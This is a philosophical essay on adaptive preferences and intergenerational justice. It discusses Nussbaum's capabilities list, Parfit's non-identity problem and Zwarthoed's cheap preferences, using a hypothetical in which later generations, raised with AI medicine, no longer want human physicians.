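Judged by satisfaction, the programme made the women worse off until the officials responded, because they had the same water as before and were much less content with it. If the officials never responded, the programme would by that measure have done little but harm. Nussbaum thinks it is progress when people realise that they have a right to better treatment, even if they don't get it yet. In the first of her two stages of progress, people come to see that their situation is bad, and in the second, they come to see themselves as citizens entitled to a better one. Vasanti had always known that her situation was bad, while Jayamma and the village women had not reached even the first stage.

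### Between satisfying every want and ignoring them all

Nussbaum places her own view between two extremes. One is subjective welfarism, which she, like Sunstein, treats as a rule that governments should count all existing preferences equally in political decisions. A government that followed this rule would have no reason to change Jayamma's wages. The other, which she calls platonism, is the view that people's desires have no bearing on what is good for them. A platonist would have to treat it as irrelevant that the village women were pleased with the changes and would not go back.

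The objection about later generations concerns well-being, so it could hold even if a rule for governments fails. Nussbaum thinks that either both hold or neither does. If habit and fear can distort preferences so much that preferences are a bad basis for a constitution, then preferences are also a bad measure of how well people are living.

A welfarist might reply that only corrected preferences should count. The economist John Harsanyi proposed using the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in the state of mind most suited to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what state of mind that is. If it excludes Vasanti's fear of her husband and includes a sense of self-worth, Harsanyi has relied on a view about how people should live, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

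The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to avoid this. He proposed counting only the desires that would survive repeated, value-free reflection on the facts. Brandt expected this to remove prejudices that people learn from their culture, such as disdain for collecting garbage. But Nussbaum notes that people also learn from their culture to hate cruelty and care about the poor, and Brandt did not want to remove those attitudes.

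She makes a similar point about a group of self-employed women in Ahmedabad, who gained confidence by watching videos of other poor women learning new skills. Other videos could have taught them to hide in the house all day. According to Nussbaum, we call the change an improvement because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good. The same applies to the girls in Indian villages whose ambitions rose after a woman led the council. Calling their old ambitions too low requires some view of what girls should be able to do.

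Nussbaum therefore states her view of the good openly, in a list of ten central capabilities that she derives from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity:

1. living to a normal age
2. bodily health, including enough to eat
3. bodily integrity, including safety from violence
4. using one's senses, imagination and thought
5. having emotional attachments to other people
6. practical reason, which means being able to plan one's own life
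7. affiliation, or living with others on terms of mutual respect
8. a relationship with other species and the natural world
9. play and recreation
10. control over one's environment, both through politics and by holding property

Nussbaum holds that a society is not fully just unless it guarantees every citizen each of these up to some threshold, however rich it is. People don't have to use them. She describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil and wished in some ways to return to it, but vehemently opposed making other women wear one.

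Nussbaum still gives desire a secondary role. She revised the list after discussions with women's groups and with scholars from many countries, and she gave property rights more prominence because women in India cared so much about them. She also borrows a test from Elster, who thought that learning is harder to reverse than habit. Women who have learned to read don't want to become illiterate again, and she writes that none of her stories "could plausibly be told in reverse".

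That argument is convincing for a single life, but a country can go backwards over two generations without anyone changing their mind. A grandmother who can read would never agree to lose the ability, but her grandchildren would have nothing to give up if nobody taught them. Nussbaum also argues that governments which deny people central capabilities tend to be unstable. Yet the women in Andhra Pradesh apparently put up with dirty water until they learned about it from an outside programme, so people can tolerate such a loss for a long time.

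### Sour grapes and lifelong habit

Nussbaum criticises Elster for looking only at people who wanted something and gave it up. Sen's examples include people who have been used to a deprivation all their lives, or who have always heard that some good was not meant for people like them. Nussbaum thinks most of the interesting cases among women are of this kind. Sen's theory therefore covers the physician's granddaughter, while Elster's does not.

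Nussbaum also thinks Elster condemns too much. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and most people who dream of being great opera singers, as she did, settle for something else. These people have done what the fox did, and they are probably better off for it. Nussbaum says Elster needed an account of which things people have a right to, in order to explain why it is sad when a serf gives up on political equality but fine when a child gives up on flying.

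She is a little unfair to Elster. She takes him to hold that nobody can autonomously want something unless they are free to do otherwise. But he offered that freedom only as a way to rule out one suspicious cause of a want, so he did not have to condemn every want formed without it. His main example, the villagers of 1750, also involves lifelong habit.

More fundamentally, Elster faulted preferences for how they were formed, while Nussbaum faults them for what the person has to do without. Under her approach, a habitual preference not to have one of the central capabilities counts for nothing, while an equally habitual preference to have it does count. She can therefore assess the granddaughter's contentment with machines without knowing how it arose, but she needs to know whether a human physician, or something that depends on having one, belongs on the list of central capabilities.

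### Did the women ever adapt?

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) agrees that the women Nussbaum describes were badly off but denies that their preferences had adapted. Vasanti had always ranked a home without beatings highest, but she reasonably believed that her only choices were a home with occasional beatings or no home at all, and she preferred the first. She was mistaken, because her own family took her back, and she then chose the home without beatings. Jayamma looked at how other women in her position fared, concluded that she could not get a better job, and spared herself the frustration of longing for one.

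This defence depends on a distinction between desires and preferences. Baber uses "desire" to mean a felt craving, and "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another after careful thought and with all the relevant information. People can therefore prefer something that they don't crave or have never heard of. For example, a student might sign up for Spanish because she doesn't know that Sanskrit exists. If she would choose Sanskrit once she knew about it, she already prefers it. On this account, even the fox preferred the grapes throughout and only stopped longing for them.

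Baber illustrates a real change of preference with the bank employees held hostage by robbers in Stockholm in 1973. They became attached to the robbers, rejected help from the authorities, and defended the robbers after being freed. The women in Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, demanded clean water once they believed they could get it, and Baber thinks it unlikely that they would ever have said they enjoyed being malnourished.

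Baber interprets surveys about wife-beating in a similar way. A woman who tells an interviewer that a beating can be justified may be reporting the local rule without endorsing it, particularly if she knows of no other rule. In Nigeria, the share of women who called wife-beating acceptable fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013. Baber suspects that such shifts happen because women learn how people live elsewhere. The same may be true of the Indian villages that got cable television. If so, women learned from the programmes about an option they would have chosen earlier had they known of it.

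Baber complains that Nussbaum was speculating when she wrote that Jayamma had no sense of being wronged. But Baber did not interview Jayamma either, and her picture of Jayamma calculating her odds is just as speculative. Baber's interpretation fits the village best, because the women there lacked information about their own health, and fits Jayamma less well, because she knew what the men earned.

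If Baber is right, step 3 of the objection is much harder to establish. People in a narrower world can be perfectly content and still have unsatisfied preferences for things they know nothing about, so an unmissed loss can leave them worse off by their own standard. But Baber's argument covers only people who would choose the missing thing if they knew about it. The granddaughter might learn everything about human physicians and still choose the machine. In Zwarthoed's Plastic Trees World, people might read every surviving book about forests and be glad to live without insects. In either case, Baber would have no grounds for saying that they had lost anything, and the objection would apply to them in full.

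### Whose judgement gets discounted

Other critics worry about how people are treated once someone calls their preferences adaptive. In a 2011 book on women's empowerment, the philosopher Serene Khader accepted that some preferences deserve suspicion. She defined these as preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. But she warned development workers not to assume that a woman who accepts a bad arrangement can't think for herself. The woman may be giving up one good to protect another, for instance by deferring to her in-laws because her children depend on them. Khader wanted outsiders to work out with the woman herself what she needs.

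Many disabled people say they are happy with their bodies and would not want a cure. Critics often dismiss this as adaptation. In a 2009 article, the philosopher of disability Elizabeth Barnes objects that they can do so only if they have already decided that being disabled is bad, which is what the disabled person denies. A woman who is glad to be a woman in a sexist society has also formed her preferences in difficult conditions, but few people would tell her she is deceiving herself.

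Someone who was born deaf and is content is much like the granddaughter. Neither has given anything up, and people who grew up differently think each is missing something. Barnes's argument therefore also applies to anyone who pities the granddaughter, since they may be assuming that life with human doctors is better simply because it is the life they know.

In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) argues that Nussbaum never defined adaptive preferences and relied on examples that seem obvious. On Terlazzo's reading, a preference is adaptive if the person fails to value something on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, perhaps only if unjust deprivation caused the failure. This makes Nussbaum's account perfectionist, meaning it assumes that some things are good for people whatever they think of them. Nussbaum rejected perfectionism in her later work,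 but Terlazzo believes that her account of adaptive preferences still depends on it.

Terlazzo distinguishes two ways of respecting people: letting them live by their own convictions, and recognising that those convictions may be worth having. Nussbaum does the first by offering capabilities that nobody has to use, but Terlazzo thinks she fails to do the second. If a woman sincerely rejects something on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, the state will leave her alone, but its constitution will still rest on the judgement that she is wrong.

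This disrespect has different consequences when the people concerned are not yet born. Officials who dismiss what a poor or disabled person tells them may go on to interfere in that person's life. A generation that leaves a forest standing for successors who may not care about forests doesn't interfere with them in the same way, since the successors can ignore the forest or cut it down. The forest may still burden them, because land under trees can't be used for houses. But successors can usually reverse a decision to preserve something, while they can't reverse the loss of all trees.

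### Does adaptation explain anything?

In 2017 the philosopher Dale Dorsey argued that adaptive preferences are a red herring. We may think it is bad for Jayamma to accept unequal pay but harmless for a child to give up on flying. Both adapted, so adaptation can't explain the difference. The difference is that fair pay matters and flying like a bird does not, and to show this we need a theory of what is good for people. Once we have that theory, Dorsey thought, calling a preference adaptive adds nothing.

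Nussbaum's own rule about habitual preferences supports him, because under that rule, whether a habit counts depends on its object. Adaptation may still be useful as evidence. If a person has had to make the best of very little, we have a reason to look beyond their contentment. But we would then have to find out how they are living, and we would need a view of the good to judge what we found.

If Dorsey is right that adaptation doesn't in itself discredit a preference, the capability approach can't refute step 1 by citing people who adapted. Nussbaum's remaining argument is that some deprivations matter in themselves. She quotes Sen's claim that if someone can't get enough food, this is important whether or not they are dissatisfied. Most people will agree, but hunger also causes pain and illness, which hungry people do not want, so a subjective welfarist can explain what is wrong with hunger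 without giving up step 1. The man who enjoys his useless bicycle is a harder case for them, because he is completely satisfied but still unable to get around.

In a later article, from 2017, Terlazzo argued that adaptive preferences need not be bad for the people who have them, since some experiences change people so deeply that what they come to want is better for them than what they would otherwise have wanted. It may still have been better for the person they were before to have changed in some other way. If so, a human physician may do the adult granddaughter no good, even though it would have been better for her as a small child to grow up in a place that had them.

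### What the approach implies for later generations

Neither Sen nor Nussbaum systematically applied the capabilities approach to future generations, so Page tried to. In his version, people who adapt their desires to a damaged climate still have a claim against those who damaged it, even if they are more satisfied than their ancestors. Earlier generations must not deprive later ones of adequate capabilities (Nussbaum's standard) or equal ones (Sen's). Much of what climate change threatens is already on Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Rising seas can ruin farmland and fresh water, and people who can't get enough nourishing food lack bodily health however they feel about it.

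To apply this to adapted successors, we have to ask what exactly they lack. Suppose that in each of the following cases nobody minds.

| What the successors lack | Central capability affected | Is it an injustice on Nussbaum's approach? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water | Bodily health | Yes |
| Any say in how their country is governed | Political control over one's environment | Yes |
| Living plants and animals | A relationship with other species | Yes, if this stays on the list |
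| Human physicians, where machines cure people equally well | None directly | No |
| Large fish to catch on holiday | None, if they have other ways to play | No |

The approach gives a clear answer when people entirely lack a central capability. If the people of an AI-dependent society had no say in their government, Nussbaum would call that unjust even if they all found politics tedious and preferred to leave it to machines. If they could still vote and hold office but needed machines to draw up the budget, it would be less clear whether they had fallen below the threshold.

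Nussbaum's evidence is weakest in the case of the plastic trees, where Barry felt most certain that something horrible would have happened. She added the capability for a relationship with nature because Scandinavian participants in her project insisted that no life without it would be truly human. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought it a romantic extra. She kept it, but with less confidence than the other capabilities, because people who are used to nature seem able to get used to living without it, and vice versa. Learning to read, by contrast, changes people's preferences in one direction only.

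Page himself has doubts about this item. He thinks it suggests that climate change is unjust because it harms animals, or our relations with them, rather than because it harms future people. He would prefer to add a capability to live in an environment free of dangerous impacts. This capability would cover floods and heatwaves, but not the Plastic Trees World, which is safe even though it has no living plants.

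Nussbaum's approach also has trouble with people who are doing fairly well. It doesn't let more of one capability make up for too little of another. A world with excellent health and no animals would therefore be unjust, and Page finds it implausible to give a relationship with other species as much weight as life itself. But if only the most vital capabilities count, most people in rich countries already have enough of them, and the approach can't tell us how to compare the claims of people who lack different lesser ones. Once everyone is above the threshold, it doesn't address the differences that remain. The passengers in Key West could still play, so under this approach they have no complaint about the loss of the big groupers.

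Stretching Nussbaum's list to cover every lost skill would imply that each generation has wronged the next, for example by forgetting how to make flint tools or navigate by the stars. This is a problem for the argument that the disappearance of human medicine damages "senses, imagination and thought" because nobody can any longer learn to reason from symptoms to a disease. Raz's rival standard requires an adequate range of options, so we don't have to name each one.

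Sen thinks that the people concerned should decide which capabilities matter, through public discussion and democratic procedures, rather than take a list from a philosopher. This is an attractive way to avoid imposing values on anyone within one generation, but between generations the original problem returns, because the people concerned will be successors whose preferences have already adapted. If they debate and decide that forests don't matter, Sen's procedure gives nobody else the authority to correct them.

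Nussbaum's list of central capabilities would offer some protection against adaptive preferences if it were fixed, but it is open to revision, and she revises it partly by asking people what they want. She concedes that if the vast majority of people did not want the central capabilities over a long period, she would lose an important political reason for them. Future people whose preferences had adapted could be such a majority. They might sincerely consult one another, find that nobody cared about other species, and remove the eighth item, which is concern for other species, just as a young fisher in the Gulf of California might leave grouper off a list of the fish that belong there.

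## Can a loss that nobody feels harm someone who would not otherwise exist?

Suppose that later people do remove other species from the list of what everyone should have. A critic who thinks they are missing something must then show that the loss harms them even though none of them feels it. Even if they did feel the loss, it would be hard to see how keeping the forests could have made them better off, because most of them would never have been born if earlier generations had kept the forests.

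### Betrayed friends and blind moles

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) asked in *Death* how death can be bad for someone who is no longer there to mind it. If nothing is bad for people unless they suffer from it, he argued, then a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back has had no misfortune if he never finds out. Nagel found this view too restrictive. He added that if betrayal is bad for the man in itself, we can explain why discovering it would hurt him.

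Nagel then imagined an intelligent man with a brain injury that leaves him in the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies the few desires he still has, and he is free from care. Most people would think this a terrible misfortune for him, and not just for his family. Yet he is in much the same state as he was at three months old, when nobody pitied him. Nagel answers that we pity the adult he used to be. A person has a history and a range of possible futures as well as a present state of mind, and the injury ended the life this man would have gone on to lead, while an ordinary baby with the same desires has suffered no such loss.

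The physician whose hospital switched to AI has a history of this kind, because she once did the work she no longer misses, but her granddaughter has no such history. A person's possibilities may matter even without one, though. If someone gave a healthy baby a drug that kept her an infant for life, on Nagel's account she would be the victim of a catastrophe even though she had never been an adult, because she could have grown up.

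These examples weaken the objection less than they first seem to. The betrayed man wants loyal friends but lacks them, so a subjective welfarist can count him as worse off. The injured man no longer wants his old mind back, but he surely wanted to keep it while he had it. Nagel also mentions a man who cheerfully wastes his life trying to communicate with asparagus plants, and he presumably wants to succeed. All three fail to get something they want or once wanted. Their cases are good evidence that a harm need not be felt, but they differ from the granddaughter's because she has never wanted a human physician.

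Nagel recognised that relying on possibilities raises the question of how likely a possibility must be before its loss counts as a misfortune. Blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and he thought it would not be one for a man if human beings were naturally blind. The granddaughter's case is different, even though nobody in her world can practise medicine, because her contemporaries could have learned it if their grandparents had gone on teaching it. Nagel also doubted that what is normal settles the matter, because it might be good to live longer even though everyone dies within about a century. If a lack stopped being a misfortune once everybody shared it, a generation could make any loss harmless by making it universal.

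### What would have happened otherwise

We can't decide whether the granddaughter is worse off by comparing her life with how it was before the hospitals switched, because she didn't exist then. Many philosophers instead use the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which Hanna (2015) defends in *Harm*. On this account, an event harms you overall if you would have been better off without it. Carlson (2018) gives the matching test for benefit, on which an event benefits you overall if you would have been worse off without it. To apply either test, we imagine the possible world most like our own in which the event doesn't happen, and ask how your life goes there.

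The account can cover people who never had the thing they lack. If a thief steals medicine on its way to a patient and she dies, the theft harms her although the medicine never reached her. Critics think the account treats too many things as harms. In one example, Batman has bought golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so Batman has apparently harmed him merely by not giving him a present. Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin, though only a little, but he denies that failing to give a present is always a harm. If Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the most similar world without that decision may be one where he never has the idea, and Robin is no better off there.

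The end of human medicine could be like either case. If a consultant talked the hospitals out of firm plans to keep training physicians, their change of mind may have harmed later patients. If training was about to end anyway for lack of students, it probably didn't. We may not always be able to tell which happened. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. This problem seems especially serious for a change this large, since without it the hospitals might have kept their physicians, gone bankrupt or bought a different machine.

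This example assumes that the granddaughter's mother was already pregnant when the hospitals switched, and that without the switch the hospitals would have kept training human physicians alongside the machines. The scores below are invented, and each row has its own scale, so they are comparable only within a row.

| How we measure the granddaughter's well-being | Her life with the switch | Her life without it | Overall effect of the switch |
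|---|---|---|---|
| By the preferences she has in each life | 8 | 8 | None |
| By the preferences she actually has | 8 | 6 | Benefit of 2 |
| By the preferences she would have had without the switch | 4 | 8 | Harm of 4 |
| By pleasure and pain | 7 | 8 | Harm of 1 |
| By an objective list of health and understanding | 6 | 7 | Harm of 1 |

The top three rows all use a preference theory. A subjective welfarist will probably choose the first, as they would when comparing two generations. But here both sets of preferences belong to one person, and it is not obvious why we should ignore what the other version of her would think of her actual life.

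The fourth row gives the view of a hedonist, who thinks that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Hedonists can count an unmissed loss as a harm if what is missing would have made life more pleasant. Suppose that without the switch she would have become a physician and enjoyed solving difficult cases more than she enjoys anything she does now. She doesn't miss that pleasure, but her life still contains less pleasure than it would have, so a hedonist must say that the switch harmed her. If she would have found the night shifts miserable, the switch would have benefited her.

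In the last row, health and understanding are good for her whatever she wants or feels. Suppose the switch raises her health from 7 to 8, because the machines are slightly better than people, and lowers her understanding of illness from 7 to 4. If the two goods count equally, her average falls from 7 to 6. If health counts three times as much as understanding, she scores 7 in both lives and the switch does no overall harm. On this list, the switch still does her *pro tanto* harm, meaning harm in one respect, because it reduces her understanding whichever weights we choose.

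So the counterfactual account cannot settle whether contented successors have lost anything. Hanna allows that it may need to be combined with other theories, including a theory of well-being. Step 5 of the objection, that people have lost something only if they are worse off without it, relies on an idea very similar to the counterfactual account. A critic with a better account of well-being than the one in step 1 can accept step 5 and still reject the conclusion.

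### Why other people would have been born

The table assumes that the granddaughter had already been conceived at the time of the switch. If her parents conceived her five years later, she probably would not have existed without the switch, and the third column would have no life to describe. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) named this difficulty in *The Non-Identity Problem*.

Parfit began with the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a child a month earlier or later would have had a different child. A woman who wonders who she would have been if her parents had married other people overlooks the fact that she would never have existed.

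Large changes in technology or institutions alter when people conceive children, and with whom. After the hospitals switch, the physician no longer works nights. A student who would have met her husband on a ward studies engineering in another city and marries someone else. Even couples who would have married anyway have their children at different times. Smaller changes can also affect who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission estimate that more than a million babies may owe their existence to Erasmus, the European Union's student exchange programme.

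The children of these altered couples have children of their own, so the effect spreads. Parfit asks how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. He thinks that one or two centuries after a community makes a major policy choice, no one living in it would have existed under the alternative.

On the counterfactual account, then, none of these people is harmed. In the most similar world without the switch, the granddaughter doesn't exist, so she isn't better off there. As long as her life is worth living, it is no worse for her than never existing. Some philosophers deny that we can compare a life with never existing, but they can't say the switch made her worse off either.

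Nagel had already used the same fact to explain why people mind dying but don't mind having been born so late. He argued that anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. The granddaughter therefore can't complain that being born late deprived her of living in the age of human physicians.

This does not apply to the physician or anyone else already conceived when the hospitals switched. They would have existed anyway, so the switch could have harmed them in the ordinary way. The ministry's curriculum could also have harmed the first children taught it, since they were alive before their lessons changed.

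The American philosopher Melinda Roberts thinks that many versions of the argument also misjudge probabilities. Before the switch, this particular granddaughter was very unlikely to be born whichever way the hospitals decided. If we count that against keeping the physicians, we should also count it against the switch, and keeping the physicians may then have offered her better prospects. This is a reasonable way to judge a decision in advance. But we now know that the switch led to her birth, and many people will find it odd to say that the switch was worse for her than a choice under which she would almost certainly never have lived.

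### Successors who are not content

The non-identity problem does not depend on adaptation. Suppose the granddaughter hates the machines, longs for a human physician and rates her life at 4. If her life is still worth living, and she would not have existed without the switch, then the switch was not worse for her, even though she feels the loss.

| | She would have existed anyway | She exists only because of the switch |
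|---|---|---|
| She longs for a human physician | Neither problem | Non-identity problem only |
| She has never wanted one | Adaptation only | Both problems |

In Parfit's Depletion example, a community uses up certain resources and lives slightly better for two centuries, after which people live much worse for many centuries. Those later people aren't contented and may bitterly regret what they lack, but different people would have lived if the community had conserved its resources.

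If we could excuse leaving contented successors in a narrower world because they wouldn't otherwise have existed, we could also excuse leaving people in one they hated, as long as their lives remained worth living. Contentment would then no longer matter. But solving the non-identity problem wouldn't show that contented successors have lost anything. If the same people would exist whatever we did, as Parfit sometimes asks readers to imagine, the granddaughter would have a life to put in the third column, but we would still have to choose a row.

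A few philosophers accept that choices like Depletion are not wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, David Boonin thinks people's intuitions mislead them here. When someone's life goes badly because of another person's act, the act has usually made them worse off, and we assume the same in the rare cases where it hasn't. But many readers who understand the difference still think Depletion is wrong. The view is even harder to accept in an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A couple take $50,000 from a rich man in return for conceiving a child and handing it over at birth to be his slave. Without the contract they would have had a different child or none, and this child's life is, by stipulation, worth living. Hardly anyone thinks this makes the contract acceptable.

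### Harm as falling below a threshold

Meyer and Roser, in *Enough for the Future*, avoid the problem by comparing a person's life with a threshold. In their view, an action harms a person if it causes her to fall below a level of well-being to which she is entitled, regardless of how she would otherwise have fared or whether she would have existed. The slave child falls below any plausible threshold, and so would successors who had too little to eat.

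A threshold alone would miss many ordinary harms. If a thief steals a rich man's new convertible, the owner is still far above any threshold, but the thief has harmed him. Meyer and Roser therefore hold that an action can harm someone either by leaving her below the threshold or by making her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

The threshold is hard to set. If it were the average among a person's contemporaries, a generation could leave all its successors equally badly off without harming any of them. Setting it at the level the current generation enjoys seems arbitrary, and a poor generation would then owe its successors nothing better than poverty. Meyer and Roser argue for a fixed level at which people have enough, but they don't try to specify it exactly.

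Suppose a woman has a disease that will give any child she conceives now a slight disability. After three months of treatment she could conceive a healthy child, though it would be a different one. Meyer and Roser hold that if the first child's life would be above the threshold, she doesn't owe it to that child to wait. She may still have good reasons to wait, but they concern herself, her partner and other people.

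The granddaughter is in the same position as that child. She is healthy, comfortable and well above any plausible threshold. The clause that covers the owner of the convertible doesn't apply to her, because she would not have existed without the switch. On the combined view, nobody has harmed her, however good a life with human physicians might have been. If she is healthier and richer than most people today, raising the threshold until her life fell below it would probably put most people today below it too, which would imply that their parents harmed them by having them.

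### Rights that nobody can fulfil

Another view is that earlier people can violate their successors' rights without making them worse off. The philosopher James Woodward used the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The agent has accidentally saved Smith's life, but has still violated his right not to suffer racial discrimination. Similarly, the slave child may have a right not to be born into slavery, even though the alternative was not to be born.

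Parfit doubted that rights could solve the whole problem, because people can waive them. He recalled a British politician who welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. A man whose mother had been 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times* that his early years had been hard but his life was now well worth living. Parfit thought that if someone told this man his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could reply that he waived it.

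Others answer that being glad to be alive is not the same as giving up a complaint. But appealing to rights of this kind can also lead us to condemn too much. If a couple are slaves and cannot escape, any child they have will be born a slave. It seems harsh to say that they wrong the child by having it, although its right goes unfulfilled just as in Kavka's example.

The problem of waivers is worse when successors' preferences have adapted. A miserable successor might refuse to waive a right to what she lacks, but the granddaughter would readily waive a right to human physicians because she doesn't want them. If her waiver counts, whatever stopped her from wanting human physicians has also removed her complaint.

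It is also unclear which rights she would have. Parfit denies that people have a right to any particular resource. He does not object if a generation uses something up but invents a technology that gives its successors the same range of opportunities. He thinks each generation can claim at most an equal range of opportunities or an equally high quality of life. Adapted successors may have fewer options than their ancestors but, by their own standards, equally good lives. A right to an equal range of opportunities would therefore protect even people who live very well. But not every lost option can violate such a right, and deciding which options count requires a separate argument.

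Davidson (2008), in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations*, defends narrower rights, to one's body and property. He points out that Mexico may not disregard the damage its air pollution does to Americans just because Americans are richer. By the same reasoning, a flood caused by climate change can violate the rights of a future millionaire. He admits that the non-identity problem has no satisfactory solution yet, but thinks governments should treat climate damage as a wrong in the meantime.

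These rights apply at any level of wealth, but a missing option often damages nobody's body or property. Davidson discusses the objection that people whose great-grandparents squandered the family fortune have no right to complain. He replies that the atmosphere never belonged to anyone to squander. If that is the test, later people may have a stronger claim to wild species, which no generation made, than to medical skills, which earlier people developed and could let lapse.

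A theory that relies less on what actual successors want might avoid the problem of waivers. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, starts with a driver who speeds past you and your child and happens to miss you both. The driver has wronged you without harming you. Kumar explains this through the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that people wrong others when they violate principles nobody could reasonably reject. We judge a principle by considering standpoints rather than particular individuals. A standpoint represents what people in certain circumstances typically have reason to want, such as privacy or safety from injury. Since anyone might occupy a standpoint, it doesn't matter that a different policy would have led to different people existing.

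On Kumar's theory, the granddaughter's indifference to human physicians wouldn't settle whether the hospitals wronged her. The theory could also cover people above a threshold, because they too have reasons for wanting things. But we would have to decide what people in her circumstances typically have reason to want. If those circumstances include machines that cure everyone, perhaps people typically have no reason to want a human physician. If we ignore the machines, we are again judging her life by the standards of people who never had them.

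### A worse outcome that is worse for nobody

Parfit's own solution is that a choice can be worse even if it has no victim. Under his principle Q, when the same number of people will live whichever choice we make, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. So the 14-year-old mother should have waited because a child born later would probably have had a better life, even if she did not wrong the son she had.

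Parfit tests this idea with two medical programmes. One would screen pregnant women and treat a condition that would otherwise disable the child. The other would screen women who plan to conceive, and warn those with a different condition to wait two months until it clears. Either programme would reduce the number of children born with the same disability by 1,000 a year, but there is money for only one. If officials cancel the first, 1,000 people a year will have a disability that doctors could have prevented. If they cancel the second, 1,000 people a year will also be born with the disability, but these people would not otherwise have existed. Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile. Someone who accepts the combined view might prefer the first, because cancelling it makes particular people worse off than they would have been.

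Q does not cover choices that also change how many people live, and Parfit never found a satisfactory principle for those. If the better world is the one with more total well-being, then 100 million people with lives worth 1, a total of 100 million, are a better outcome than 10 million people with lives worth 8, a total of 80 million. Parfit called this kind of result repugnant because life in the larger world is barely worth living. Using average well-being avoids this result, but it can imply that a couple should not have a happy child merely because earlier generations were even happier.

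Kumar instead worries that if our reasons to protect the future are impersonal, they may be overridden whenever they conflict with the jobs of people now alive. People usually give priority to what they owe one another over aims that they owe to nobody in particular. Parfit thinks these reasons are no weaker, and that the objection to Depletion is just as strong as it would be if the same people were going to live either way.

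Of these answers, Q most easily counts a loss to people who are already doing very well. Parfit describes a version of Depletion in which later people live much better than we do, but less well than others would have lived if the community had conserved its resources. These later people are above any threshold, and he thinks no plausible theory gives them a right to an even better life. Q still implies that the outcome is worse, provided that the same number of people would live either way.

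But Q depends on a measure of well-being just as much as the counterfactual account does. Suppose a million people will live in the granddaughter's time whether or not the switch happens, but which people they are depends on the switch. If health and understanding count equally, as in the earlier example, people score 6 with the switch and 7 without it. Under Q, the hospitals then had a reason to keep training physicians, even though everyone born after the switch has a good life and no complaint. If we instead measure how far people get what they prefer, both populations score 8, and Q gives the hospitals no reason to have kept any physicians.

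## May one generation raise the next to want less?

People without human physicians score 8 only because they don't want any. Their parents can bring this about by raising them to want whatever will be easy to supply.

Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, calls a preference cheap if it takes few scarce resources to satisfy. We can't tell how cheap someone's preferences are from what she buys. A woman who lives on lentils but longs for the meat she can't afford has an expensive preference. Her preference is cheap if she would still choose lentils after winning the lottery, even if she doesn't admire frugality or think luxury is bad for one's character.

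### From permission to duty

Suppose each parent has one child and 200 units of nonrenewable resources to divide between the two of them. (The numbers are invented.) With the parents' tastes, a person needs 100 units to reach a satisfaction of 8, so an equal division puts everyone at 8. If the parents teach their children tastes that need only 40 units to satisfy equally well, the children will still reach 8, and each parent can use up 160.

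A subjective welfarist who wants later people to be as well off as earlier ones would not object to this division. According to Zwarthoed, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2012 that if the goal is equal well-being, parents may teach their children preferences that take few resources to satisfy. He also recognized that the parents could then keep depleting resources to satisfy their own more demanding tastes.

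Zwarthoed adds that the permission can become a duty. Once only 40 units are left, the children can reach 8 only if they have cheap tastes, so anyone who owes them equal well-being owes them an upbringing that produces such tastes. She thinks the real world may be close to this position. In 2014 the World Wildlife Fund estimated that humanity was using the ecological services of one and a half Earths and would need almost four if everyone lived like the average Dane or Belgian.

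Expensive tastes may also make people work harder and invent more, so a frugal generation could end up with less to share. Zwarthoed takes this objection from the philosopher Richard Arneson and replies that it would be rash to count on resources growing indefinitely. This reply is reasonable as a precaution, but it makes the duty depend on a forecast about resources.

The philosopher Krister Bykvist raised the same problem using the theory of well-being in *Preference Formation and Intergenerational Justice* (2009). According to the volume's editors, Gosseries and Meyer, in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*, Bykvist noted that a policy may change what future people want even if it doesn't change who they are. If only satisfied desires count, changing people's desires to fit the world is just as good as changing the world to give them what they want.

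### Adding up the lives a person could lead

Zwarthoed compares generations by their prospects for well-being, not by how satisfied they turn out to be. To measure these prospects, we list the complete life plans that a typical member of a generation could carry out, score each by how well it would satisfy the preferences that person can expect to have, and add up the scores. In Zwarthoed's illustration, both generations total 40, although the later one has lost one plan and gained another. The occupations and individual scores below are invented.

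| Life plan | Parents' generation | Children's generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Practise medicine | 14 | No longer possible |
| 2. Farm | 6 | 12 |
| 3. Teach | 20 | 15 |
| 4. Design medical machines | Not yet possible | 13 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

On this measure, the children have no complaint about the end of human medicine, because the other plans make up for it. Zwarthoed counts only preferences that a person would keep after thinking clearly, with as much information as is worth their while to collect. She also excludes preferences about other people's lives, so a person's well-being can't depend on converting their neighbours to another religion.

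She counts the plans people could follow as well as the ones they do follow, for two reasons. Nobody knows what conditions later people will face, so leaving them alternatives is safer, and it is valuable for people to choose how to pursue their own well-being. Neither reason fits well with simply adding up the plans' values. A single plan worth 40, with no alternative, has the same total as the three plans in either column. So do ten plans worth 4 each, though a person can live only one of them and would find it dismal.

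The total can also rise without anyone adding a plan. Farming may score 12 for the children, compared with 6 for their parents, because schools have taught the children to enjoy it.

### Cheap compared with what?

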